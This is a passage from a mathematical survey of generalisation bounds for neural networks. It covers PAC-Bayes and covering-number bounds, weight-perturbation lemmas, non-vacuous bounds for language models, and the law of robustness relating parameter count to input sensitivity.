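The factor $p$ makes the bound weak. With $C=\lambda=1$, the square root exceeds $1$ whenever there are more weights than examples, which is the case that needs explaining. Ledent, Lei and Kloft object in *Norm-based generalisation bounds for multi-class convolutional neural networks* (2019) that the bound remains large, and scales with the number of weights, even when training has barely moved them. That is true of the form above, but Long and Sedghi also prove a version whose main term, $\beta\lambda\sqrt{p/m}$, vanishes as $\beta$ goes to zero. This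 version is informative only if $\beta$ is below about $\sqrt{m/p}$.

Their experiment suggests that the distance does shrink as networks grow. They trained a 10-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and varied the number of channels. The generalisation gap increased with $p$ times the distance from initialisation. As $p$ grew, the gap stayed almost flat while the distance fell. This pattern is consistent with the bound, but the experiment does not test the bound's size because nobody has specified $C$.

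### Adding noise to the weights

Counting treats every point of the grid alike. Training may in fact stop close to the initialisation, in a region where the exact values of the weights matter little, and a PAC-Bayes bound can use both facts. Fix a distribution $P$ over weights before seeing the data. After training, choose a second distribution $Q$, which may depend on the data. A typical choice is the trained weights plus Gaussian noise. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, use a theorem that implies the following simpler form for the error rate. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $Q$ satisfies

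$$\mathbb E_{Q}R\le\mathbb E_{Q}\hat R+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\log(m/\delta)}{2(m-1)}}.$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(Q/P)$ under $Q$, where $Q$ and $P$ in the ratio denote densities. The divergence generalises the count of functions in the bound for a finite class. If $P$ gives equal probability to $N$ functions and $Q$ puts all its probability on one of them, the divergence is $\log N$ and the two bounds are almost the same.

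A short proof explains why $Q$ may depend on the data. For any fixed weights, the average of $e^{2(m-1)(R-\hat R)^2}$ over training sets is at most $m$ (for $m\ge8$). The same holds after averaging over $P$, because $P$ was fixed in advance. By Markov's inequality, the average over $P$ exceeds $m/\delta$ for at most a fraction $\delta$ of training sets. To pass from $P$ to $Q$, we use the fact that any function $g$ of the weights satisfies

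$$\mathbb E_Q[g]\le\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\log\mathbb E_P[e^g].$$

Setting $g=2(m-1)(R-\hat R)^2$ bounds the average squared gap under $Q$, and taking the square root gives the theorem.

Now let $P$ be a Gaussian centred at the initialisation $\theta_0$ and $Q$ a Gaussian centred at the trained weights $\theta$, both with variance $\sigma^2$ for every weight. A sample from $Q$ is $v=\theta+\sigma\xi$, where $\xi$ is standard Gaussian noise. At this sample,

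$$\log\frac{Q(v)}{P(v)}=\frac{\|v-\theta_0\|^2-\|v-\theta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}=\frac{\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2+2\sigma\,\xi\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The term with $\xi$ averages to zero, so $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$. The number of weights has dropped out.

For a distance of $10$ from initialisation, $m=50{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$, setting $\sigma=0.05$ gives a divergence of 20,000 and a square root of $0.447$. Setting $\sigma=0.1$ gives 5,000 and $0.224$. Weights that tolerate twice the noise therefore give a bound on the gap about half as large. For a million weights, the divergence of 5,000 is $0.005$ per weight, compared with 14.5 per weight in the counting example.

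The bound also contains $\mathbb E_Q\hat R$, the average training loss of the noisy networks, so it is small only if the network tolerates the noise. This is demanding, because noise with $\sigma=0.1$ in each of a million weights has a length of about $100$, ten times the distance the weights moved during training. The average loss can stay low only if the training loss is nearly flat along most directions in weight space, as Keskar and colleagues found even around sharp solutions. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, caution that rescaling a ReLU network's weights can change this flatness without changing the function the network computes.

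### From noisy networks to the trained one

The theorem so far applies to networks with noisy weights. *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017) uses the margin to transfer it to the trained network.

Suppose that, with probability at least one half, the noise changes every class score by less than $\gamma/4$ on every allowed input. Keep only the noise vectors for which this holds. They change the difference between any two scores by less than $\gamma/2$. If the trained network misclassifies a test example, the noisy network's margin there is below $\gamma/2$. Conversely, if the noisy network's margin on a training example is below $\gamma/2$, the trained network's margin is below $\gamma$. The PAC-Bayes theorem links the noisy networks' performance on the training set to their performance on new data, and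 so, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R\le\hat R_\gamma+4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\log(6m/\delta)}{m-1}},$$

where $R$ is the trained network's error rate and $\hat R_\gamma$ is the share of training examples with margin at most $\gamma$. It remains to find out how much noise the outputs can absorb.

### How a weight error travels through the layers

Consider a ReLU network with weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_L$, no biases, and inputs of length at most $B$. Let $z_i$ be the vector that layer $i$ produces before its ReLU. Change each $W_i$ to $W_i+U_i$, call the new vectors $\hat z_i$, and let $\Delta_i=\|\hat z_i-z_i\|$. For the first layer, the input $x$ takes the place of $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_0)$, so $\Delta_0=0$. Adding and subtracting one term splits the error after layer $i$ into two parts:

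$$\hat z_i-z_i=(W_i+U_i)\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat z_{i-1})-\mathrm{ReLU}(z_{i-1})\big)+U_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_{i-1}).$$

The first part is the old error, which layer $i$ passes on. The second is a new error, which the change in layer $i$ creates. ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors or the length of one, so in terms of spectral norms

$$\Delta_i\le\big(\|W_i\|+\|U_i\|\big)\Delta_{i-1}+\|U_i\|\,\|z_{i-1}\|,\qquad \|z_{i-1}\|\le B\prod_{j<i}\|W_j\|.$$

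Follow the error that starts in layer $i$. Its initial size is at most $\|U_i\|\,B\prod_{j<i}\|W_j\|$, and every later layer multiplies it by at most $\|W_j\|+\|U_j\|$. If no layer changes by more than a fraction $1/L$ of its own spectral norm, these later factors together are at most $(1+1/L)^L\le e$ times $\prod_{j>i}\|W_j\|$. The two products contain every layer's norm except $\|W_i\|$. Multiplying and dividing by that norm, and summing over the layers, gives the perturbation lemma:

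$$\|f(x;\theta+u)-f(x;\theta)\|\le e\,B\Big(\prod_{j=1}^L\|W_j\|\Big)\sum_{i=1}^L\frac{\|U_i\|}{\|W_i\|},$$

where $u$ collects all the changes $U_i$.

The product in the middle is the standard upper bound on the input-Lipschitz constant. It appears because a changed weight produces an error inside the network, and the later layers transform that error exactly as they would transform a change in their input. Input sensitivity is therefore already part of the most common bound on parameter sensitivity. The lemma is reasonably accurate for a chain of single neurons. With ten weights of $2$ and an input of $1$, increasing every weight by 1% raises the output by $107$, and the lemma's bound is $278$.

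### How large is the resulting bound?

To finish the proof, Neyshabur and colleagues choose the noise level. In a network with at most $h$ units per layer, Gaussian noise matrices have spectral norm at most $\sigma\sqrt{2h\log(4Lh)}$ in every layer, with probability at least one half. Inserting this in the lemma determines how large $\sigma$ may be while the scores still move by less than $\gamma/4$. With a prior centred at zero, the divergence is the sum of squared weights over $2\sigma^2$, and the result is

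$$R\le\hat R_\gamma+O\left(\sqrt{\frac{B^2L^2h\log(Lh)\,\prod_i\|W_i\|^2\,\sum_i\frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{\|W_i\|^2}+\log\frac{Lm}{\delta}}{\gamma^2m}}\right).$$

The Frobenius norm $\|W_i\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $W_i$. The proof can assume that all layers have equal spectral norm, because a ReLU network can shift scale from one layer to another without changing its outputs. It also repeats the argument for a grid of possible norms, because the prior must not depend on the trained weights.

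In a favourable example, a network has three layers of width 600, each with spectral norm $1$ and squared Frobenius norm $10$, and its inputs have length $1$. No margin in this network can exceed $\sqrt2$, so $\gamma=1$ is a generous choice. The noise level from the proof is then about $0.0001$, the divergence is about $1.3$ billion, and with 50,000 examples the bound on the error rate is about $640$.

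Part of the excess comes from using the spectral norm, which measures the most that a layer can stretch an incoming error. A matrix $W$ stretches an error in a random direction by only about $\|W\|_F/\sqrt h$, which in this example is $0.13$ instead of $1$. Neyshabur and colleagues also compare their result with classical bounds based on the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class of functions can label in every possible way. For ReLU networks, the VC dimension grows roughly like the depth times the number of weights. Even if the product of norms divided by the margin stays constant, their bound is smaller only when $\|W_i\|_F^2$ is well below $(h/L)\|W_i\|^2$. Unstructured random matrices do not satisfy this condition in deep networks.

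### The same product from a covering argument

Shortly before, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, had derived nearly the same expression by a counting argument. They cover the possible outputs of the first layer on the training inputs, then cover the second layer's outputs for each element of that cover, and continue through the last layer. The approximation error from one layer again passes through all later ones, so the product of spectral norms appears in this bound too.

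Their cover of a single layer is not a grid of weights. A matrix with bounded norm is close to an average of $K$ matrices from a fixed list of simple ones, and the error falls like $1/\sqrt K$. Choosing $K$ items from a list whose length is twice the number of matrix entries gives a log covering number of about $K$ times the logarithm of that length. For the whole network,

$$\log N\le\frac{\|X\|_F^2\log(2h^2)}{\epsilon^2}\Big(\prod_i s_i^2\Big)\Big(\sum_i(b_i/s_i)^{2/3}\Big)^3,$$

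where $X$ holds the training inputs, $h$ is the largest width (input and output included), $s_i$ bounds the spectral norm of layer $i$, and $b_i$ bounds another norm of its difference from a fixed reference matrix. Here $\epsilon$ measures the combined error over all training examples.

The size of the layers now appears directly only inside a logarithm, although $b_i$ can also grow with width, but the product of norms is now outside the logarithm. For twenty layers of spectral norm $2$, the squared product is about $10^{12}$, and its logarithm is about $28$. Long and Sedghi compare the two approaches on a fully connected network with $L$ layers, each with $D$ units and spectral norm $2$. For fixed $\lambda$, their bound on the gap grows like $DL$, while that of Bartlett and colleagues grows like $2^LL^{3/2}D\log(DL)$. The second bound can be smaller for shallow networks with small norms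 and many weights.

Bartlett and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which shows that the exponential product is not just a weakness of the proof. If we know only the product of spectral norms for a class of ReLU networks, the class's ability to fit random signs grows in proportion to that product. A better bound therefore needs more information, such as how the layers act on actual data. Refinements that use activation patterns supply some of this information.

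In their experiments, Bartlett and colleagues used the bound to compare networks, not to certify an error rate. They trained the image classifier AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with real and with random labels. The product of spectral norms tracked the gap between test and training error closely, while the Euclidean norm of the weights did not. The product kept growing after the gap had levelled off, but dividing it by the margins removed this growth.

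Both groups agree that the revised covering bound is at least as strong as the PAC-Bayes bound. The PAC-Bayes proof is simpler, though, and researchers continue to build on it. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) starts from the same condition on random weight perturbations and recovers the spectral bound for equal, independent Gaussian noise.

### Worst-case changes to the weights

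PAC-Bayes proofs use weight noise as a proof technique, and the final result may apply to an unperturbed network. *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) studies weight changes that could occur in practice, such as hardware faults or rounding to save memory. It allows every entry of a weight matrix to change by up to $\epsilon$, in the worst direction.

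If only hidden layer $i$ changes, the output of each of its neurons changes by at most $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the layer's inputs. Each later hidden layer multiplies the largest error by at most the largest absolute row sum of its weight matrix, and the last layer converts this error into a change in the margin. This is the perturbation lemma with different norms, except that Tsai and colleagues use the actual size of the incoming vector, whereas the lemma uses a product over the lower layers.

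The generalisation bound compares the worst-case loss under weight perturbations on new data with that on the training set. The bound is reported to be informative in this setting. However, it applies to networks trained to withstand weight changes and does not explain why networks trained in the ordinary way generalise.

Two other kinds of analysis also use the weights. Stability arguments bound how far the trained weights move when one training example is replaced. If they move by at most $\tau$ under stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and the loss has parameter-Lipschitz constant $G$, the expected generalisation gap is at most $G\tau$. Information-theoretic bounds depend on how much information the trained weights contain about the training set. For a loss between $0$ and $1$, the expected gap is at most $\sqrt{I/(2m)}$, where $I$ is the mutual information between the weights and the data.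 Noise in the weights limits $I$, so tolerance to that noise helps here too.

### Bounds below one

A bound on an error rate is vacuous if it exceeds $1$, as most of the values computed above do. Dziugaite and Roy showed in 2017 that a bound can be non-vacuous. They measured the effect of noise on the network itself instead of using worst-case formulas.

They first trained a network with SGD on 55,000 images to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Then they used gradient descent to minimise an upper bound derived from the PAC-Bayes theorem, adjusting the centre of $Q$ and a separate noise variance for every weight. Weights that hardly matter can therefore receive a lot of noise. They centred $P$ at the random initialisation, so that only the distance the weights moved from it counted. The table gives three of their seven experiments.

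| | True labels, one hidden layer of 600 | True labels, two hidden layers of 1,200 | Random labels, one hidden layer of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 471,000 | 2,384,000 | 472,000 |
| Divergence | 5,144 | 8,558 | 201,131 |
| Training error with noise | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.112 |
| Test error with noise | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.503 |
| Bound | 0.161 | 0.223 | 1.352 |

For all six networks trained on true labels, the bound lies between $0.161$ and $0.223$. This is about five to seven times the error on test images, but it is computed from the training data alone. The best known upper bounds on the VC dimension of these networks range from 26 to 187 million, which is too large to give a useful generalisation bound with 55,000 examples. Multiplying the number of weights by five raises the bound only from $0.161$ to $0.223$. Training practically the same architecture on random labels instead of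 true ones multiplies the divergence by $39$.

The guarantee applies to a network that has gone through an extra round of optimisation and draws fresh noise for its weights at each prediction. The original SGD solution remained well inside the region the noise covers, which suggests it was already in a flat area. A guarantee for the original network would need a further argument.

### Language models

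For language models, researchers have returned to bounds based on counting models. They give each possible model a code and a prior probability that falls exponentially with the length of the code. The finite-class bound then holds with the code length, in natural units (nats), in place of $\log N$. Rounding the weights to a few bits each gives short codes. Rounding perturbs every weight, so a model with low parameter sensitivity keeps its performance under coarse rounding and has a short code. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber gave a similar argument for flat minima in 1997.

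*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) treats whole documents as the independent examples. The loss is the average number of bits needed to encode a token (a word or word fragment), and guessing uniformly gives a loss of $15.62$. The best bound was $12.12$, for a model restricted during training to a small random subspace of its weights. An ordinary model did much better on held-out text ($4.35$ bits, against $10.53$ for the restricted model), but its bound was $70.76$. The compression that made the $12.12$ bound possible also made the restricted model's text ungrammatical.

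*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) treats each token, rather than each document, as a data point. Tokens in a document are not independent, so the proof uses an inequality for martingales (random sequences whose expected next change, given the past, is zero). This yielded informative bounds for models up to LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion weights, compressed only by rounding the weights to between two and four bits each. A rough calculation shows why the bounds are informative. At two bits per weight, the code is about $9.7\times10^{10}$ nats long. The data set has 1.2 trillion tokens, so the square-root factor is about $0.2$. With a loss range between 15 and 20 bits, the bound on the gap is three to four bits per token, well below the 15 bits of uniform guessing.

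The guarantee is narrower than the usual one because it covers only new draws of the next token after contexts in the training data. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the quantity it bounds is still meaningful, because many different tokens can follow the same context. In an approximate test with GPT-2 models of several sizes, this quantity had a 97.9% correlation with average accuracy on other tasks.

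Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, sharpened the token-level bound and asked how it changes with model size. They consider models trained with about 20 tokens per weight, roughly the best use of a fixed computing budget. Such models have fewer weights than data points, so counting works much better than it does for image classifiers. If $b$ is the number of bits per weight, the complexity is $\mathcal C\approx(p/m)\,b\log2$, where $m$ now counts tokens. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the bound on the gap is

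$$\mathcal C\log V+\Sigma\sqrt{\mathcal C}+\sqrt{2\mathcal C}+\text{the rise in training loss from rounding}.$$

Here $\Sigma$ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. When $\Sigma$ is small, the leading term is proportional to $\mathcal C$ instead of $\sqrt{\mathcal C}$, an improvement because $\mathcal C$ is well below $1$.

The worked example uses $b=3$ and $V=50{,}000$, which gives $\mathcal C\approx1/9$. The four terms are about $1.22$, $0.03$, $0.47$ and $0.10$ nats per token, or $1.8$ in total. The training loss is about $2$ nats, so the bound guarantees a loss of at most about $3.8$ on new tokens, compared with $11$ for uniform guessing. The tests used Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion weights.

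As models grow at a fixed number of tokens per weight, $\Sigma$ and the loss from rounding both fall, so the bound improves. But these two terms contribute only $0.13$ of the $1.8$ nats in the example. A large improvement requires $\mathcal C$ to fall, which happens if larger models can be rounded more coarsely and need fewer bits per weight. Finzi and colleagues support this by separately estimating that the information training transfers from the data to the model grows more slowly than the number of weights.

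## What can be proved by bounding both sensitivities at once?

Together, the two bounds show that a network with too few weights can fit noisy labels only by being highly sensitive to its input. Bubeck and Sellke proved this in 2021 and called it the universal law of robustness.

Suppose there are $m$ training examples with $d$ inputs each, and the labels lie between $-1$ and $1$. The noise level $\sigma^2$ is the average variance of the label once the input is known. No predictor has an expected squared error below $\sigma^2$, so a network with a training error of $\sigma^2-\epsilon$ must have fitted some of the noise. Let the class have $p$ weights and a parameter-Lipschitz constant of at most $J$, and let any two allowed settings of the weights be at most $W$ apart. If $m$ and $d$ are large enough and the inputs satisfy a condition called isoperimetry, then with probability at least $1-\delta$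 every function in the class with training error at most $\sigma^2-\epsilon$ has

$$\mathrm{Lip}_x\ \ge\ \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma\sqrt{Cc}}\sqrt{\frac{md}{p\log(1+60WJ/\epsilon)+\log(4/\delta)}},$$

where $C$ is an unspecified constant and $c$ depends on the input distribution. Up to constants and logarithms, the right-hand side is $\sqrt{md/p}$. Fitting $m$ labels at all generally takes about $m$ weights, but fitting them with a bounded input-Lipschitz constant takes about $md$.

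The bump function that memorised coin-flip labels can be modified to show that the trade-off is essentially the best possible. The modified function projects the inputs onto a fixed subspace with $p/m$ dimensions and places the bumps there, which requires about $p$ numbers. The projection shrinks the distances between inputs by a factor of about $\sqrt{p/(md)}$, so the bumps must be steeper by a factor of $\sqrt{md/p}$.

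### Isoperimetry

Isoperimetry means that a slowly varying function has almost the same value at almost every input. Formally, every bounded function $f$ with input-Lipschitz constant $L$ must satisfy

$$P\big(|f(x)-\mathbb E f|\ge t\big)\le 2e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)}.$$

The uniform distribution on a sphere has this property, and so does a Gaussian with variance $1/d$ in each coordinate, for which $c=1$. For this Gaussian with $d=784$ and $L=1$, the probability that $f$ differs from its mean by $0.5$ or more is below $10^{-42}$. Inputs spread along a line segment in the same space behave differently, because position along the segment is a 1-Lipschitz function that varies over the segment's whole length. The theorem also allows a mixture of several isoperimetric distributions, such as one for each class of image.

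### The proof

The first case is a single function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$, chosen before the data, with labels decided by coin flips. To fit all the labels, $f$ must equal $1$ at about half of the inputs and $-1$ at the rest. The mean of $f$ is at least $1$ away from one of these two values, so $f$ takes that value with probability at most $2e^{-d/(2cL^2)}$. A perfect fit requires all of the roughly $m/2$ independent inputs with that label to land where $f$ takes that value, which has probability at most about $e^{-md/L^2}$, up to constants in the exponent.

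For $m=60{,}000$, $d=784$ and $L=c=1$, this probability is about $e^{-11.7\text{ million}}$. Without a limit on input sensitivity, a fixed function with values $\pm1$ fits the labels with probability $2^{-60{,}000}$, or about $e^{-41{,}600}$. Limiting input sensitivity makes the exponent about 280 times larger in magnitude.

The parameter-Lipschitz constant limits how many functions have to be considered. As in the covering argument through the weights, a finite set of $N$ networks approximates the whole class. The probability that any of them fits is at most $N$ times the probability for one, so a fit is unlikely unless $\log N$ is at least 11.7 million. If each weight contributes 14.5 to $\log N$, as in the earlier counting example, this requires about 810,000 weights. Without the bound on input sensitivity, the same calculation requires only about 2,900.

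Real labels are partly predictable, and the fit need not be perfect. Let $g(x)$ be the mean label at $x$ and $z_i=y_i-g(x_i)$ the noise in the $i$-th label. Then

$$\frac1m\sum_i(f(x_i)-y_i)^2=\frac1m\sum_i z_i^2+\frac2m\sum_i z_i\big(g(x_i)-f(x_i)\big)+\frac1m\sum_i\big(g(x_i)-f(x_i)\big)^2.$$

The first term is close to $\sigma^2$, the average of $z_ig(x_i)$ is close to zero, and the last term is never negative. So the training error can be $\sigma^2-\epsilon$ only if $f$ correlates with the noise. Allowing for random fluctuations, Bubeck and Sellke show that the average of $z_if(x_i)$ must be at least $\epsilon/4$. The mean of $f$ contributes little to this average because the noise averages nearly to zero. By isoperimetry, the deviations of $f$ from its mean are of order $L\sqrt{c/d}$, and the probability that they contribute $\epsilon/8$ or more is at most $2e^{-\epsilon^2md/(10^4cL^2)}$.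 Multiplying this bound by the number of functions gives the law.

$L$ affects the exponent directly, but $J$ affects it only through $\log J$. For a network of depth $D$ with bounded weights, $\log J$ grows roughly in proportion to $D$, which weakens the lower bound to $\sqrt{md/(Dp)}$. The dependence on depth almost disappears if the product of the layers' spectral norms is at most polynomial in the problem size.

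### The law as a generalisation bound

Bubeck and Sellke also read their result as an improved generalisation bound for smooth functions. Take $N$ functions with values in $[-1,1]$ and input-Lipschitz constant at most $L$, and a bounded loss that changes by at most $1$ per unit of output. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the generalisation gap of every function is at most a constant times the largest of

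$$\sqrt{\frac1m},\qquad L\sqrt{\frac{c\log N}{md}},\qquad \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{m}}.$$

The ordinary bound for a finite class contains the term $\sqrt{\log N/m}$. Low input sensitivity multiplies this term by $L\sqrt{c/d}$, which is $1/28$ for $L=c=1$ and 784 inputs. In the earlier example of a million weights with $\log N$ of 14.5 million, the term is $15.5$ for 60,000 examples, and the factor reduces it to $0.56$. The unspecified constant could still make the bound exceed $1$.

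The law of robustness follows directly. A function with training error $\sigma^2-\epsilon$ has a gap of at least $\epsilon$, so for large $m$ the middle term must be at least of order $\epsilon$. $L$ must therefore be at least of order $\epsilon\sqrt{md/(c\log N)}$.

This result gives no improvement over the ordinary bound once $L$ reaches about $\sqrt{d/c}$, because a function with values in $[-1,1]$ then varies as much as the ordinary bound allows. The guaranteed upper bounds on $L$ are very loose for large trained networks, so the result is more useful for understanding smooth classes than for certifying a particular network.

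### Without a bound on the weights

The law can fail if the weights can be arbitrarily large. Bubeck and Sellke divide the sphere into $2^d$ cells according to the signs of the coordinates. With at most $2^d/100$ random inputs, most inputs are alone in their cell. For each of the $2^{2^d}$ ways to label the cells, some function with Lipschitz constant of order $d^{3/2}$ matches the labels away from the cell boundaries. A three-layer network can compute any of these functions, depending on the value of its one adjustable weight. With high probability, some value of this weight fits at least three quarters of the random labels.

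The parameter-Lipschitz constant of this family is only $1$, but the law fails because the weight ranges up to $2^{2^d}$. The count of functions depends on the product $WJ$, and here $\log(WJ)$ is far larger than the number of examples. Low parameter sensitivity therefore limits the number of functions only when the weights are bounded too. The example uses an activation function built for the purpose, and Bubeck and Sellke left open whether ReLU networks allow a similar construction.

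Two-layer ReLU networks do not need the restriction on weight size. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, conjectured that a two-layer network with $k$ neurons that fits $m$ random labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least order $\sqrt{m/k}$, whatever the size of its weights. Fitting the labels smoothly would then take roughly one neuron per example. For inputs of dimension $d$, the network has about $kd$ weights, so the rate agrees with the universal law. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved the conjecture for ReLU networks up to one logarithmic factor, for inputs drawn from a sphere or a Gaussian.

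Shmalo's proof derives the missing bound on the weights from input sensitivity. Each ReLU neuron creates a crease in the function along a hyperplane, where the slope changes by some amount $\alpha$. The proof merges neurons that share a hyperplane. All other neurons are then affine near almost every point of the crease, so they cannot cancel the change. The slope of an $L$-Lipschitz function lies between $-L$ and $L$, so $|\alpha|\le2L$ for inputs in a ball. Rewriting the network in terms of its creases gives bounded parameters, so the covering argument works however large the original weights were.

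### Without isoperimetry

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, allow any distribution of inputs in a unit ball. Their lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is of order $\epsilon\sqrt{m/p}$, without the factor $\sqrt d$. They suggest that about $m$ weights may therefore be enough for smooth fitting on general data, but a lower bound cannot prove that any number of weights is enough. They also present the result as confirming the two-layer conjecture for networks with bounded weights. But the conjecture has the number of neurons under the square root, and their theorem has the number of weights, which is about $d$ times larger.

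This bound probably reveals little about smoothness. Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Price of Robustness* that a concentration inequality of this kind improves on Hoeffding's inequality only for very small Lipschitz constants. Hoeffding's inequality applies to any function with values in $[-1,1]$, however rough. If $p$ is small enough for $\epsilon\sqrt{m/p}$ to be large, the same counting argument with Hoeffding's inequality shows that no function in the class fits below the noise level, whatever its Lipschitz constant.

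Wu and colleagues also prove, without using isoperimetry or the weights, that any function that fits the data below the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of at least order $\epsilon m^{1/d}$. This growth with $m$ is as slow as for evenly spaced points with random labels. For $m=60{,}000$, the factor $m^{1/d}$ is $2.1$ at $d=15$ and $1.08$ at $d=150$, and the theorem's constants divide it by more than 700. The growth, which Wu and colleagues call a "curse of big data", becomes a serious obstacle only when $m$ is exponential in $d$.

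Part of the original law still holds under a weaker form of concentration. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) replaces the Gaussian tails in the definition of isoperimetry with exponential ones, which covers distributions such as products of Laplace distributions. The rate $\sqrt{md/p}$ holds as long as $p$ times the usual logarithm is at most about $61m$. Beyond that, the guarantee drops to about $m\sqrt d/p$. Since $p=md$ violates the condition whenever $d$ is above 61, the theorem with exponential tails rules out smooth fits only for networks with fewer than about $m\sqrt d$ weights. Peter also constructs distributions for which the drop does occur when $p$ is extremely large.

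All of these results give necessary conditions. According to Peter, Bombari and colleagues (2023) found that random-feature models, which train only the last layer, stay sensitive at every size under their measure. They also found that certain models that approximate very wide networks do reach the law's rate once $p$ exceeds about $md$.

### MNIST and ImageNet

In a discussion they call "highly speculative", Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with the adversarially trained MNIST networks of Mądry and colleagues. Accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around $2\times10^5$ weights and reached about 95% at $3\times10^6$. With 60,000 images and an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law's estimate $md$ is between $9\times10^5$ and $9\times10^6$, or roughly $10^6$ to $10^7$ weights. They consider this a better prediction than the classical rule of one weight per example,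 which gives a number of order $10^4$.

The comparison depends on several questionable assumptions, most of which the paper lists. The effective dimension is uncertain, and "noise" has to mean the couple of per cent of images that good models get wrong. The experiments measured test accuracy under attacks that change every pixel slightly, whereas the law concerns training error and Euclidean distance. The theorem also requires $m\epsilon^2$ to be at least 20,000, but for $\epsilon=0.02$ it is $24$. The experiments therefore agree with the law only on the scaling $md$, and the jump in accuracy occurred below the predicted range.

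For ImageNet they estimate that robust models need at least $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ weights, while the robust networks of the time had $10^8$ to $10^9$. This assumes an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the 200,000 input values. Using the earlier estimate of about 40 for the effective dimension would give $5.6\times10^8$ weights, which would remove the shortfall. However, they note that data on a small manifold can behave as if the dimension were higher.

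### Classifiers and robust test error

The law concerns real-valued outputs. A classifier predicts the label with the highest score, and multiplying all scores by ten changes the Lipschitz constant but none of the predictions. von Berg and colleagues therefore replace the Lipschitz constant with class stability $S$, the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. For a finite class of $N$ two-label classifiers with $\log N\ge m$, they show that any classifier that fits well below the lowest error rate achievable in the class has

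$$S<\max\left\{\frac{3K}{\epsilon}\sqrt{\frac{c\log N}{md}},\ \sqrt{\frac{8c}{d}\log\frac{6K}{\epsilon}}\right\},$$

with an unspecified constant $K$. Reading $\log N$ as the number of weights, they conclude that high stability requires $p\approx md$.

For a classifier that assigns each label to at least a quarter of the inputs, the theorem improves on the bound from isoperimetry alone by at most a constant factor. The signed distance to the decision boundary is a 1-Lipschitz function, so under isoperimetry it stays close to its mean. That mean must be near zero because both labels are common, so $S$ is at most about $4\sqrt{c/d}$ however many weights the classifier has. Since $\log N\ge m$, the theorem's bound is never smaller than a constant times $\sqrt{c/d}$.

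For infinite classes, the covering argument has a separate problem, because nearly equal weights can give opposite classifiers. For example, the score $w\tanh(x)$ barely changes when $w$ goes from $0.001$ to $-0.001$, but every predicted label flips. von Berg and colleagues handle this by requiring the scores to be far from zero on average, relative to their Lipschitz constant.

The experiments used fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers, trained to at least 99% training accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Stability, estimated with adversarial attacks of increasing size, rose with width and then levelled off, roughly in line with test accuracy. The MNIST networks used a step function as their activation, so the pattern does not depend on smooth scores. On synthetic Gaussian data with a large variance, stability eventually fell as width increased. The experiments support a link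 between width and stability but do not test the threshold $md$.

Mandal, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, studied the robust loss, which is the worst squared error within distance $\rho$ of each input. It depends only on the largest and smallest values of $f$ within that distance. Both values, as functions of the input, have the same Lipschitz bound as $f$, so the robust loss is at most twice as complex as the ordinary one. This lets them recover the order $m^{1/d}$ without referring to the weights. A refined version for functions with small robust loss depends on $\rho$, and for fixed $\rho$ its lower bound levels off as $m$ grows.

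They also measured how the sensitivity of networks trained on MNIST changes with the amount of data and the number of weights, and reported that it follows $m^{1/d}$ more closely than $\sqrt{md/p}$. This is weak evidence against the law of robustness, because both expressions are lower bounds for functions that fit noise, and a trained network may be much more sensitive than either bound requires. MNIST also has few wrong labels, and neither theorem applies without noise.

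## How does a layer turn an input perturbation into a weight perturbation?

The law of robustness assumes separate bounds on input sensitivity and parameter sensitivity, but in a neural network the two are linked. The first layer multiplies the input $x$ by a weight matrix $W_1$, and the rest of the network receives only the product $W_1x$ (plus a bias, which doesn't affect this argument). A change to $x$ and a change to $W_1$ therefore have the same effect on the output if they alter this product in the same way.

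Suppose the input moves from $x$ to $x+\delta$, so that the product changes by $W_1\delta$. To get the same effect from the weights, add the matrix

$$V=\frac{W_1\,\delta\,x^\top}{\|x\|^2}$$

to $W_1$. Since $x^\top x=\|x\|^2$, we have $Vx=W_1\delta$, and so $(W_1+V)\,x=W_1(x+\delta)$. This is exact for a $\delta$ of any size, whatever the later layers do. Of all the weight changes with this effect, $V$ has the smallest Frobenius norm, which is $\|W_1\delta\|/\|x\|$ and therefore at most $\|W_1\|\,\|\delta\|/\|x\|$.

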